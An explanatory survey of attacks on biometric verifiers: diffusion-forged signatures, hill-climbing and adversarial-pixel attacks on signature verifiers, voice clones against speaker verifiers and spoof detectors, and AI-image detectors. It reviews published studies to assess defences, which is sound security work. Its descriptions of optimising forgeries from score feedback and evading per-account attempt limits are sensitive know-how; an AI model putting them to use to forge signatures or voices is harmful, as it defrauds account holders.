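AuthSig uses a diffusion model to redraw a person's signature from a few genuine samples. One part of the network encodes the signature's content, such as its letters and strokes, and another encodes the style in which the person wrote it. The software hides a 48-bit code in small changes of style, so each redrawn signature is valid for only one document. Its developers trained it on 120 people and evaluated it on 30 others. They measured image quality and how reliably software could recover the code, but did not test the signatures against a verifier. If the redrawn signatures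 would pass as genuine, a forger could use the same method without the code.

The closest recent measurement used ordinary handwritten words rather than signatures. In *InkShield*, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the diffusion model One-DM a single word by each of 161 people and used it to generate 80 other words in each person's style. They then used two networks trained to recognise handwriting to match each of the 12,880 images to a writer. The table shows how often the right writer ranked first.

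| Handwriting | ResNet50 network | DeepWriter network |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 79.84% | 65.15% |
| Generated from one real word | 13.20% | 10.68% |
| Random guess | 0.62% | 0.62% |

One-DM clearly captured some of each person's style, since its words were matched to the right writer about 20 times as often as by chance. It also missed a great deal, because real words were matched about six times as often as generated ones. *Generating Synthetic Data with Diffusion Models for Writer Identification* (Yazbeck et al., 2026) reports that adding words from another diffusion model, DiffusionPen, to real training data made a network better at recognising writers, which is further evidence that generated words preserve some of what identifies a writer.

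The correct writer ranked among the top five of 161 for 38.73% of generated words with one network and 34.31% with the other. The matching rates do not translate into a false acceptance rate (FAR), because ranking writers is a different task from deciding whether one sample is close enough to its references. A verifier could accept a word even if the correct writer ranked only third.

Xiong and colleagues developed InkShield to make this copying harder. InkShield slightly alters the edges of the pen strokes in a handwriting sample before the owner publishes it, which reduced the rate of correct matches to about 2%. It doesn't protect samples that were published untreated, and a forger may already have one.

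Signatures could be easier or harder for a diffusion model to imitate than the words One-DM generated. A forger needs to reproduce only one piece of writing and may have several examples of it, whereas One-DM had no examples of the person writing the words it had to generate. But signatures are more stylised than ordinary handwriting, and there is much less data to train a generator on.

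## Forgeries optimised against the signature verifier

Most of the generators described so far learned only from signatures. An attacker making an optimised forgery uses the responses of the target verifier or a substitute, and the result may not look much like the customer's signature. The term "skilled forgery" covers only imitations, so a low error rate on skilled forgeries doesn't show how well a verifier withstands an attacker who searches for whatever it will accept.

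In the two-feature example, a perfect imitator would produce a signature at (0, 0), the centre of the customer's genuine signatures. An impostor who starts from his own signature at (6, 0) and can see the verifier's response only has to bring the shape score below 3. He can stop at 2.9, even though a signature with that score would still be very unusual for this customer.

### People who could see their scores

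A person can search this way too, if the verifier returns a score. Belem de Oliveira and Guest asked 15 people to forge signatures on a tablet and, after each attempt, showed them a commercial verifier's match score, from 0 to 100. The signatures came from nine other people, and ten assessors had classed them as simple, medium or complex by how hard they looked to forge. Each forger copied six signatures from still images, with unlimited time to study them and up to five attempts at each.

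Scores generally rose over the five attempts at simple signatures. On average they stayed flat for medium signatures and went up and down for complex ones, which suggests trial and error. Most scores stayed below 80, and Belem de Oliveira and Guest conclude that the verifier resists unskilled forgers. But they don't report how many genuine signatures would also score below 80.

All 15 forgers saw their scores, so practice alone might explain the improvement on simple signatures. Sanchez-Reillo let forgers make unlimited attempts without feedback, but used different signatures, so comparing the two studies can't settle the question. A single score probably doesn't help a person much, because he can't work out from it whether to write faster or change the slant, and he can't change one thing while repeating everything else exactly.

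### Programs that follow the score

A program can make such controlled changes. In a hill-climbing attack, it alters a fake slightly, submits it, keeps the alteration if the score improves, and repeats. Gómez-Barrero, Galbally Herrero and colleagues (2011) used a version of this method against an online signature verifier, with data from two collections of 330 and 400 people. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded, using few scores. The program started from a rough estimate of the customer's stored features and refined it, so an attacker would have to inject a list of features instead of signing on a tablet.

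An attacker can also run the search offline, away from the target verifier. In *Hill-Climbing Attacks and Robust Online Signature Verification Algorithm against Hill-Climbing Attacks*, Muramatsu (2010) generated forgeries this way by hill-climbing and then submitted them to the verifier. Adding the same kind of search to the verifier made it more resistant to these forgeries.

More recent research has concentrated on offline verifiers, which read images of signatures. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026), several studies have successfully attacked these verifiers, but there is very little research on adversarial attacks against systems that read pen movements.

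### Getting a customer rejected or a forger accepted

In *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019) attacked verifiers on the MCYT, CEDAR, GPDS-160 and PUC-PR signature collections. They trained a separate classifier for each customer on five of that customer's genuine signatures and five from each of the other customers. The classifiers used features from either SigNet or local binary patterns, a hand-designed method that records whether each pixel is lighter or darker than its neighbours.

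For each customer, they chose signatures that the verifiers had classified correctly and tried to reverse the decision by altering the pixels. A rejection attack alters a genuine signature so that the verifier rejects it, perhaps so that someone can disown a cheque later. An acceptance attack alters a forgery so that the verifier accepts it.

Their strongest attack came from Carlini and Wagner. For an image X, it looks for the change δ that minimises

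size of δ + c × penalty(X + δ)

where the penalty falls as the verifier gets closer to the wrong decision. The program tries different values of c and keeps the smallest one that works, so it alters the image as little as possible. It needs gradients, which SigNet provides but local binary patterns do not.

The table gives results for SigNet features with a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary. The average change is the root mean square change per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 255 apart, for attackers with a complete copy of the verifier.

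| Attack | Average change | Success with a complete copy | Success with the bank's network but own classifier | Success with own network and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine signature rejected | 1.31 | 100% | 78.2% | 6.9% |
| Skilled forgery accepted | 2.99 | 100% | 66.7% | 2.3% |
| Random forgery accepted | 5.98 | 98.9% | 42.5% | 0% |

With a complete copy of the verifier, the attack nearly always worked, but getting a forgery accepted took two to five times as much change as getting a genuine signature rejected. Weaker methods also had more trouble getting forgeries accepted. An attack that takes a single step along the gradient got every genuine signature rejected, but got only 41% of skilled forgeries and 3% of random ones accepted. Two methods that used only the verifier's scores or decisions got at least 97% of genuine signatures rejected, but got about 1% of skilled forgeries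 and no random ones accepted.

This difference makes sense because a signature will be rejected for almost any large enough departure from the customer's usual one, whereas a forgery has to move towards one small region to be accepted. A random forgery also starts further from that region than a skilled one. Imitation and search therefore work well together. Lopresti and Raim's search for a handwriting key, for example, succeeded only from a close starting point.

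The searches without gradients may have failed because they had at most 1,000 steps to adjust 33,000 pixels. Gómez-Barrero and colleagues searched over features instead, which is probably a much smaller problem.

The successful acceptance attacks often left visible noise. One random forgery that the verifier accepted had an average change of 10.34, and a person could see the noise in it. Hafemann and colleagues contrast these results with attacks on photographs, for which they cite an average change of 0.004. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Carlini and Wagner scaled pixels from 0 to 1. If the 0.004 is on that scale, it equals about 1 on the 255-point scale, and forgeries needed roughly three to six times as much change as photographs, not a thousand times.

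### Similar error rates, different resistance

Verifiers using local binary patterns were much less accurate than those using SigNet. On MCYT, their equal error rate (EER) on skilled forgeries was 26.5% with a linear classifier and 27.0% with one that draws a curved boundary. Despite these similar error rates, 46% to 49% of acceptance attacks succeeded against the linear classifier and none against the other. A bank choosing between the two on EER alone would miss this difference.

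The formula for the curved classifier's score suggests why:

score = b + sum of (weight × e^(−γ × distance))

The sum runs over certain training signatures and uses the distance from each one to the new signature. If an input is far from all of them, every exponential is close to zero and the score is close to b, so the verifier rejects the input if b is below the threshold. By contrast, a linear classifier's score can keep rising as the features move in one direction, even when the result no longer resembles a signature.

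The same property would make genuine signatures easy to push out of the accepted region, and every rejection attack on the curved classifier succeeded. Some of those successes have little practical value. In one set of attacks, the average change was about a billionth of a grey level, so small that saving the image in an ordinary format would erase it. No acceptance attack succeeded against the curved classifier, but this result should be treated with caution because the attackers had no gradients to follow, and a stronger search might have succeeded.

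### What the attacker has to know

Few attackers would have a complete copy of a bank's verifier, so Hafemann and colleagues tested two attackers with less information. Both used genuine signatures by the customer and by other people to train a substitute for the customer's classifier. One had the bank's feature network, while the other had to train one, using the same design and training procedure but different people's signatures.

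The attack weakened only moderately when the attacker lacked access to the customer's classifier, but it almost stopped working without access to the network, with acceptance falling to 2.3% for skilled forgeries and zero for random ones. In object recognition, attacks often carry over between networks trained on different pictures of the same kinds of object. Signature networks trained on different people, however, learn to separate different writers, so a change that moves a forgery closer to the customer's signatures in one network's features may not do so in the other's.

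When the attacker trained his own network as a substitute for the verifier, the cruder rejection attack worked better. The one-step attack still got 60% of genuine signatures rejected, compared with 6.9% for the stronger attack. The stronger attack stops soon after crossing the substitute's decision boundary, so a small difference between the two verifiers can make it fail. The one-step attack changes the signature more, and almost any large change can get a genuine signature rejected.

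A bank could therefore protect itself against this kind of acceptance attack by keeping its network private instead of using a publicly available one. But the low success rates come from methods that were not specifically designed to work across networks, and methods designed to do so might succeed more often.

All these attacks altered digital images, which an attacker could submit to a banking app that accepts a picture of a cheque. On paper, an attacker can print dark marks over a signature but can't remove ink. In early tests by Hafemann and colleagues, that restriction increased the amount of change needed for an attack by about 50%. The marks would also have to still work after the small shifts and rotations introduced by photographing or scanning the paper.

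### Training on altered signatures

In adversarial training, developers add altered images to the training data with their correct labels. Hafemann and colleagues tried two versions, both applied only to the feature network. Ensemble training used one-step alterations made with the network itself and with two others. The second version, which Madry and colleagues had proposed, trains on the most damaging small alteration it can find:

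minimise the average of [largest loss(X + δ) for any δ below a size limit]

A higher limit made the network less accurate, so the chosen limit was a compromise between accuracy and resistance. The table shows how much an attacker with a complete copy of the network then had to alter an image.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Ensemble training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine signature rejected | 1.31 | 1.35 | 3.19 |
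| Skilled forgery accepted | 2.99 | 4.71 | 6.18 |
| Random forgery accepted | 5.98 | 8.61 | 10.81 |

Worst-case training roughly doubled the change needed to fool the verifier, but the attacks still succeeded at least 93% of the time. The larger change makes the marks easier for a clerk to notice, but that benefit is lost in a fully automated system, where nobody looks at the signatures.

However, the training raised acceptance of altered skilled forgeries from 41% to 49% against the simpler one-step attack. When the attacker had to train their own network, acceptance rose from 2.3% to 8.0%. The defended network may have been slightly worse at recognising unaltered skilled forgeries, which would leave them closer to the decision boundary.

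A simpler defence is to erase faint grey marks before verification, since a signature is mostly dark ink on blank paper. With ordinary training, this cut the strongest attack's success from 100% to 12% for skilled forgeries and from 99% to zero for random ones. It worked badly with worst-case training, where 77% of skilled and 45% of random forgeries still fooled the verifier after cleaning. The attacker needed heavier marks to fool the stronger network, and many of these were too dark to be erased.

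The attacker in these tests didn't know about the cleaning. An attacker who did could use only marks dark enough to survive it, though that would make the search harder. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, reports that attacks on signature verifiers succeed more often with poor-quality signatures and that training on adversarial examples has not fixed this.

### Altering both signatures in a pair

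Some verifiers compare two images and accept them if their features are similar enough. In *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked such verifiers by training a generator to alter images so that genuine pairs score as less similar and false pairs as more similar. Training requires the verifier's gradients, but afterwards the generator alters a new image in a single pass.

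On signatures, the attack cut one verifier's accuracy from 100% to 50%, a second's from 98.2% to 32.4%, and a third's from 97.0% to 50.1%. The first is called SigNet but is a different network from the SigNet by Hafemann and colleagues.

These figures don't show how many forgeries would get past a bank. The generator altered both images in each pair, whereas an attacker normally can't alter the bank's reference sample. Accuracy also combines false rejections with false acceptances. If half the pairs are genuine, a verifier that rejects everything is 50% accurate, and the verifier at 32.4% must have rejected at least 35% of the genuine pairs and accepted at least 35% of the forged ones.

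More detailed results for the main target, a system that checks whether the same person filled in two ballot marks, show the same asymmetry. The average similarity score fell from 9.99 to −2.48 for genuine pairs but rose only from 0.64 to 3.34 for false pairs. The system's threshold corresponds to a score of about 5.6, so the average false pair would still fail.

Access to the verifier mattered here too. Zhao and colleagues also tried an attack that estimated gradients from the verifier's responses, using 428 queries per pair. It lowered accuracy on ballot marks from 95.4% to 91.9%, whereas their own attack lowered it to 38.6%.

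### Twenty attempts

An attacker doesn't need a clever search if he can keep trying. SigNet-F accepted 3.66% of skilled forgeries on GPDS-160. If every attempt has that chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0366)^n

| Attempts | At least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 10.6% |
| 10 | 31.1% |
| 20 | 52.6% |

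A random forger, with a 0.02% chance each time, would have only a 0.4% chance of success in 20 attempts.

Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that a revision of the US guidelines tightened the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. False match rates normally count impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone, so it is fairer to compare the new limit with the 0.02% rate, which is twice the limit, than with the 3.66% rate, which is 366 times the limit. A verifier could meet such a requirement and still accept many skilled forgeries.

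The 53% figure is too high if some customers are much easier to forge than others. Suppose one customer in ten has a false acceptance rate of 36.6% and the rest have a rate of zero. The average is still 3.66%, but a forger who makes 20 attempts against a randomly chosen customer has only a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating the same mistake also lowers the chance of success, because a forger who always gets one stroke wrong may fail all 20 times.

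If the forger learns from his attempts, the 53% estimate is too low. For example, if his chance starts at 3.66% and rises by one percentage point after each attempt, his chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 94%. With a limit of three attempts it is 13%, not much more than the 10.6% without learning.

NIST requires verifiers to limit failed authentication attempts. A limit for each customer stops someone from repeatedly attacking one account, but not from forging one signature for each of 20 customers. If those attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 53%. To detect this, a bank would have to look for unusual numbers of rejected signatures across all accounts.

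Hiding the score makes hill-climbing harder, but an attacker can still learn from accept or reject decisions. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) demonstrated this with face verifiers in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*. Once their program had found one accepted list of features, it repeatedly halved the gap between accepted and rejected lists to locate the boundary. It then used points on the boundary to work out the customer's stored features. This took about 2,000 attempts, compared with about 50 when the verifier returned scores. The attacker has to submit features directly, as in the attack by Gómez-Barrero and colleagues. A strict limit on attempts would stop either version.

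*Fighting Counterfeits with Cyber-Physical Synergy Based on Physically-Unclonable Identifiers of Paper Surface* (2024) also recommends limiting attempts, or replacing the distance score with one that leaks less, such as a correlation. Switching to correlation may not help much, because Rahimi and colleagues recovered stored features from systems that use cosine similarity, and correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each list's average.

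Hiding scores and limiting attempts do not stop an attacker who can optimise forgeries on his own copy of the bank's network. In the 2019 tests, an attacker who had this network but not the customer's classifier got two-thirds of altered skilled forgeries accepted without any feedback from the bank's verifier.

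## Cloned voices and speaker verification

Speaker verification checks whether a recorded voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be, for instance when a customer phones a bank. It is the closest parallel to signature verification among identity checks, because researchers also report separate error rates for zero-effort impostors, who speak in their own voices, and for deliberate attacks, called spoofs.

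But hardly any of these spoofs come from human mimics. According to *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), impersonation has received less attention than the other main kinds of attack and usually takes special expertise, whereas anyone can get software that synthesises speech, converts one voice into another or replays a recording. Speech research therefore offers little evidence on whether a clone fools verifiers better than a talented mimic does, but a great deal on how verifiers withstand software attacks.

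### How a verifier compares two voices

A speaker verifier works much like a writer-independent signature verifier. A neural network called a speaker encoder turns a recording into a voice embedding, a list of numbers that should stay much the same whatever the person says. If a is the embedding of the customer's reference recording and b is that of the new caller, the usual score is their cosine similarity:

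score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24/25, or 0.96. The verifier accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold.

Developers train the encoder on real recordings of many people, so it learns to tell speakers apart, as SigNet learned to tell writers apart. This training does not teach it to distinguish synthetic speech from real speech.

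Cloning software often contains a speaker encoder too. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) describes zero-shot systems, which need no further training for a new target. The encoder computes an embedding from the target's recordings, a decoder turns the embedding and a text into a description of how the speech should sound, and a vocoder turns that description into audio. A few-shot system instead adjusts the generator using the target's recordings. Several of the zero-shot systems collected for the paper used the same encoder design, ECAPA-TDNN, as the verifier under attack. Their generators therefore start from roughly what the verifier measures, and a clone that preserves this will score like the target even if it has other flaws.

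In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), Hong, Jiang and colleagues cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They then tested the clones against an ECAPA-TDNN verifier whose threshold let through 0.01% of impostors. The verifier accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the clones, depending on the cloning system. The clones' average similarity to their targets ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two real recordings of the same person typically score 0.6 to 0.8.

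The verifier was therefore about 4,300 times as likely to accept even the least successful clones as it was to accept an impostor. The corresponding ratio for skilled signature forgers against SigNet-F was about 180. Hong and colleagues don't report how many genuine speakers the verifier rejected, so it is hard to tell whether a bank could have used a stricter threshold without turning away too many real customers.

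### Adding a spoof detector

The usual defence is a second classifier, trained on real and synthetic speech, that decides whether a recording is of a real voice. Speech researchers call it a countermeasure, or spoof detector. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026) notes that neither classifier is enough alone, because a verifier can accept a clone and a spoof detector doesn't check who is speaking. In the two-feature signature example, the verifier corresponds to the shape rule and the spoof detector to the line-quality rule, and applying both rules rejected both types of forgery.

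Developers can require a caller to pass both the speaker verifier and the spoof detector, combine the two scores, or train one network to do both jobs. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results of the latest in a series of public challenges, describes some unusual combinations. One team took the lower of the two scores, so that a high score on one test could not make up for a low score on the other. Another multiplied the verifier's score by the detector's score raised to the 1,000th power. If the detector's score lies between 0 and 1, 0.9999 becomes 0.90 but 0.99 becomes 0.00004, so even slight suspicion is enough to reject the caller.

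The leading teams all kept the two classifiers separate. They used one or two verifiers but 3 to 12 spoof detectors, which suggests they found more to gain from detecting spoofs than from telling speakers apart.

### One cost for three kinds of error

Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed a measure that works for any of these designs. It charges a system for three kinds of error at a single threshold:

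cost = α × FRR + (1 − γ) × FAR(impostors) + γ × FAR(spoofs)

The weights depend on how common and how costly each case is. For ASVspoof 5, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, assumed that 94.05% of callers are genuine, 0.95% are impostors and 5% are spoofs, and that a false acceptance costs ten times as much as a false rejection. This gives

α = 0.9405 / (10 × 0.0095 + 10 × 0.05) ≈ 1.58

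γ = (10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.0095 + 10 × 0.05) ≈ 0.84

A system that accepts everybody has a cost of 1. The following error rates are invented.

| System | FRR | FAR (impostors) | FAR (clones) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 2% | 1% | 60% | 0.54 |
| Verifier and spoof detector | 5% | 1% | 6% | 0.13 |

The verifier alone would look better in a test without clones, because it accepts no more impostors and turns away fewer customers. This measure depends on the mix of attacks, as the combined error rates for signatures do, but here the assumed mix is explicit.

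Published evaluations normally use the threshold that gives the best result on the test data. For stand-alone spoof detectors, the organisers also tried a threshold fixed in advance, at about −0.64. The detector with the lowest equal error rate (EER), 2.59%, accepted every spoof at that threshold because its scores all lay between 0 and 1. Replacing each score y with log(y / (1 − y)), which can be negative, largely solved the problem. A bank that installed the original detector with that threshold would have had no protection against spoofs, despite the low EER.

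### The ASVspoof challenges

The first ASVspoof challenge, in 2015, tested the detection of synthesised and converted speech, and the 2017 round moved to replayed recordings. The 2019 round introduced neural synthesis and, according to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), attracted 63 teams. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) describes the first round without training data matched to the test, a change meant to reflect uncertainty about future fakes.

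Most of the earlier data came from about 100 people recorded in studio conditions. ASVspoof 5 used audiobooks that nearly 2,000 volunteers had recorded with their own equipment.

| Part of the data | Speakers | Real recordings | Spoofs | Attack methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation of spoof detectors | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

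The training, development and evaluation parts of ASVspoof 5 share no speakers or attack methods, though some evaluation attacks are variants of development ones. ASVspoof 5 therefore measures error on unseen methods but provides no comparable figure for known ones. Experts who contributed attacks could also test them against substitute verifiers and spoof detectors and then adjust them, so some of the cloned voices were optimised to fool such systems as well as generated.

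The organisers' verifier, which had no spoof detector, produced these EERs on the evaluation data.

| Attack | EER |
|---|---|
| Zero-effort impostors | 5.22% |
| DiffVC, which converts voices with a diffusion model | 9.96% |
| DiffVC with a filter optimised against a speaker verifier | 29.30% |
| XTTS, neural synthesis | 31.88% |
| YourTTS, neural synthesis | 38.44% |
| ZMM-TTS, neural synthesis | 44.64% |
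| MaryTTS, which joins recorded fragments | 49.80% |

An EER near 50% means the verifier can't distinguish the attack from the target. The most successful attack used the oldest technique, which Ballard and colleagues also used to forge handwriting in 2006. It joins fragments of the target's real speech, so each fragment keeps the real voice, and the joins may barely affect an embedding of the whole recording.

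A listener would probably notice the joins in the MaryTTS recordings. Wang and colleagues (2025) found them obvious, and software that estimates speech quality could separate these recordings from real speech with an EER of 13%, compared with 43% for ZMM-TTS. So a clone can fool a verifier without sounding convincing to a person. Not every clone succeeds, though. Three of the eight development attacks gave EERs of about 1.5% to 2.1%, close to the 1.88% for impostors in the same data.

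Adding a good spoof detector greatly lowered the combined cost, which was 0.69 for the organisers' verifier alone. The best entry limited to the challenge's own data and VoxCeleb2, a speaker-recognition dataset, reduced it to 0.28. The best entry overall, which used a network first trained on a huge collection of unlabelled speech recordings, reduced it to 0.08.

In the separate contest for spoof detectors, the lowest EERs were 8.61% using only the challenge's data and 2.59% using outside data as well. The 2.59% result is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the signature comparison, because none of the 16 attack methods appeared in the challenge's training set. But the test and training recordings came from the same collection of audiobooks, which made the task easier than checking an unknown caller's voice.

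### Older detectors and newer clones

Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one detector design on data from different ASVspoof rounds to see how detectors age. After training on the 2019 data, it had an EER of 6.35% on the 2019 test and 10.86% on the newer ASVspoof 5 test. Training it on ASVspoof 5 data instead lowered the EER on the newer test only to 10.55%.

By the method Müller and colleagues used, 4.2 points of that 4.5-point rise come from hardness and 0.3 from difference, the opposite of what they found for web clips. But ASVspoof 5's test attacks use different methods from its training attacks, so some of the apparent hardness is probably unfamiliarity. Newer training data helped much more on a collection of web clips of celebrities and politicians, reducing the EER from 10.68% to 2.50%.

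Other tests showed a much steeper rise. Hong and colleagues trained a spoof detector on their three cloning systems, and its EER was 0.83% on new speakers cloned by the same systems but 24.84% on eight other systems. The test of those eight systems had only 326 clips. The systems come from papers published between 2022 and 2024, so they were unfamiliar to the detector but not necessarily newer than the ones in its training data. A change of language evidently caused less trouble than a change of generator, since the detector had trained on Mandarin but had EERs of only 3.48% and 4.59% on English spoofs from ASVspoof 2021.

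The Hong study doesn't fully separate the effect of new generators from that of new recordings. *TwinShift* (Hong, Chung and colleagues, 2025) came closer by taking all its real speech from one collection. Its four detectors were trained on clones made with F5-TTS and tested on clones made with HierSpeech++. The average EERs were as follows.

| Generator | Speakers seen in training | New speakers |
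|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS (seen in training) | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| HierSpeech++ (unseen) | 39.6% | 54.8% |

The detectors' performance dropped far more with a new generator than with new speakers, and with both it was slightly worse than guessing. Detectors trained on HierSpeech++ clones in another part of the study had an average EER of 1.7%, so these clones aren't especially hard to detect. As with skilled signature forgeries, the detectors failed mostly because they had learned to detect other flaws. None of the four had the extensive pre-training on speech that helped the best ASVspoof entries, so a stronger detector might have had a smaller drop.

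The main *TwinShift* benchmark also changes the real speech, and its results suggest how much that matters. Three of its six datasets take their real speech from the same two sources. Detectors trained on one of these three had an average EER of only about 4% when tested on another of the three, which had a different generator and different speakers. Their average EER was 53% when tested on the other three datasets. Those datasets used different kinds of generator as well as different recordings, so the gap can't be attributed to the recordings alone.

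Some newer generators, but not all, are harder to detect. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) reports that the leading detectors had EERs below 2% on part of ASVspoof 2021, but the lowest EER on RFWave, a newer vocoder, was 23.58%.

### Do easy fakes predict hard ones, or hard fakes easy ones?

The first prediction was that low error on easy fakes is weak evidence of low error on hard ones. The verifier that Hong and colleagues tested clearly supports this, since it rejected nearly every impostor but accepted about 61% of the clones overall. For spoof detectors, the evidence is more about unfamiliar fakes than hard ones. Wang and colleagues tested four leading ASVspoof 5 entries on other collections. The two with the lowest EERs on ASVspoof 5, 3.30% and 3.37%, had the highest on the web clips, 13.37% and 14.71%. The one with the highest EER on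 ASVspoof 5 did best on the web clips, at 6.85%. Four systems are too few for a firm conclusion, but a buyer who relied on the challenge ranking would have chosen badly for web clips.

There is stronger evidence that training on sophisticated fakes can leave a detector poor at detecting crude ones. The ASVspoof 5 training spoofs all came from neural systems. Among entrants who used only the challenge's data, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, an older non-neural system, while XTTS, a neural voice cloner, was among the easiest. The four leading entries also had equal error rates (EERs) of 10% to 12% on the spoofs from 2015. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls unseen methods the hardest problem in the field, including methods that don't produce high-quality speech.

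The most extreme case is in *TwinShift*, where detectors trained on clones from OZSpeech, a high-quality generator, had EERs of 94% to 97% on clones from MeloTTS. Detectors trained on clones from ParlerTTS or ElevenLabs had EERs below 15%. An EER above 90% means that the OZSpeech detectors consistently scored fakes as more genuine than real speech. They had probably learned some difference between the recordings that was reversed in the second dataset, much as a signature verifier might learn the background colour in CEDAR.

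Pre-training can fix this kind of failure. MaryTTS was one of the easiest attacks to detect for the ASVspoof 5 entries that could use outside data, most of which had pre-trained networks. This fits the signature results, where SigNet rejected most skilled forgeries after learning only from genuine signatures.

### Training on many generators

*SpeechFake* (2025) directly tests the prediction that training helps most against fakes from the same source. Its detectors were each trained on one of eight recent generators. They did well on their own generator and inconsistently on the others, although the detector trained on FireRedTTS also worked on ChatTTS. The two generators may leave similar flaws, but the experiment doesn't identify them.

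Training detectors on more varied data usually helps, but it has not closed the gap. Wang and colleagues trained detectors on combined datasets and tested them on 14 collections.

| Training data | EER over all 14 collections |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2015 | 25.95% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 21.84% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 15.20% |
| ASVspoof 2015 and 2019 | 23.15% |
| ASVspoof 2015 and 5 | 12.65% |
| All three | 14.09% |

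Adding the oldest spoofs to the newest ones improved the detector, which supports the prediction, but adding the 2019 data as well made it worse. The sets differ in size, real recordings and generators, so this test is less controlled than the one by Huang and colleagues, who kept the number of samples per generator fixed.

A later challenge, WildSpoof 2026, used a much larger training set called SpoofCeleb. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes it as containing real speech from 1,251 people and about 2.4 million fakes from 23 synthesis systems. Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, trained on it and reached an EER of 0.16% for spoof detection on data of the same kind. However, they report that unseen datasets such as ASVspoof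 5 remained a serious difficulty, even after training on fakes from 23 systems.

### Reference recordings

A reference signature helps expose a skilled forger because he can't reproduce everything in it. A reference recording helps expose a human impostor for the same reason, but it is less useful against a clone, which software builds from recordings of the same voice. More reference recordings may help the verifier model the customer's voice more accurately without providing examples of synthetic speech.

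Most spoof detectors therefore analyze only the new recording. *Speaker-Aware Anti-Spoofing* (2023) proposes also giving the detector the average embedding of the customer's reference recordings, so that it can check for signs of forgery specific to that person. However, zero-shot cloning systems are designed to reproduce the same embedding, which weakens this approach.

Reference recordings can even help the attacker. When planning their attacks, the ASVspoof 5 organisers expected the strongest clones to come from speech secretly recorded while the customer was using the verification system, because these clones would match the reference's room and microphone as well as the voice.

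## Detectors of AI-generated images and identity documents

A signature or speaker verifier checks a sample against one person's reference samples, but a detector of AI-generated images usually has nothing to compare an image with. The detector's genuine class is every real image, from holiday photographs to X-rays and screenshots, and no training set covers more than a small part of that.

In the formula for a classifier's best score, g(x) now stands for the density of all real images instead of one customer's signatures. A detector can therefore accept fakes from a new generator, which raises its false acceptance rate (FAR), or flag unfamiliar real images as generated, which raises its false rejection rate (FRR). The closest equivalent among signature verifiers was SigNet-F's forgery output, which used no reference sample and did much worse on writers outside its training data.

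### Measuring how well a detector ranks images

Image researchers mostly report accuracy or the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of fakes a detector catches against the share of real images it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real image, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the invented example with ten genuine signatures and ten skilled forgeries, the genuine signature scores higher than the forgery in 92 of the 100 possible pairs, so the verifier, whose equal error rate (EER) was 20%, has an AUC of 0.92.

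Like the EER, the AUC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, so a detector with a high AUC can still miss most fakes in practice. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on images from 42 recent generators. One detector had an AUC of about 0.92 on one generator's images but caught only 35% of them at its default threshold.

### One generator for training, another for testing

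Researchers have typically trained a detector on images from one generator, usually a GAN called ProGAN, and tested it on 19 others, according to *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* (2026). Another common test uses GenImage, a collection of images from eight older generators. In *EIB-Net* (2026), a detector trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 99.89% accurate on that generator's images and averaged 83.51% on unseen generators. The second figure may be too high, because *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that compression and resolution confound GenImage results, so a detector can do well by learning how the files were saved. Signature verifiers could similarly identify CEDAR's forgeries by their white backgrounds.

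*SciFigDetect* (2026) reports a cleaner test with two current generators, Google's Nano Banana and an OpenAI GPT image model. The researchers trained several detectors on real scientific figures and figures from only one generator, then tested them on figures from both. The table shows the average share of generated figures that the detectors caught.

| Generator used in training | Nano Banana figures caught | GPT figures caught |
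|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 83.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT | 26.1% | 87.5% |

After training on Nano Banana figures, the detector Effort caught 97.57% of them but only 28.40% of GPT figures, so its FAR rose from 2.4% to 71.6%.

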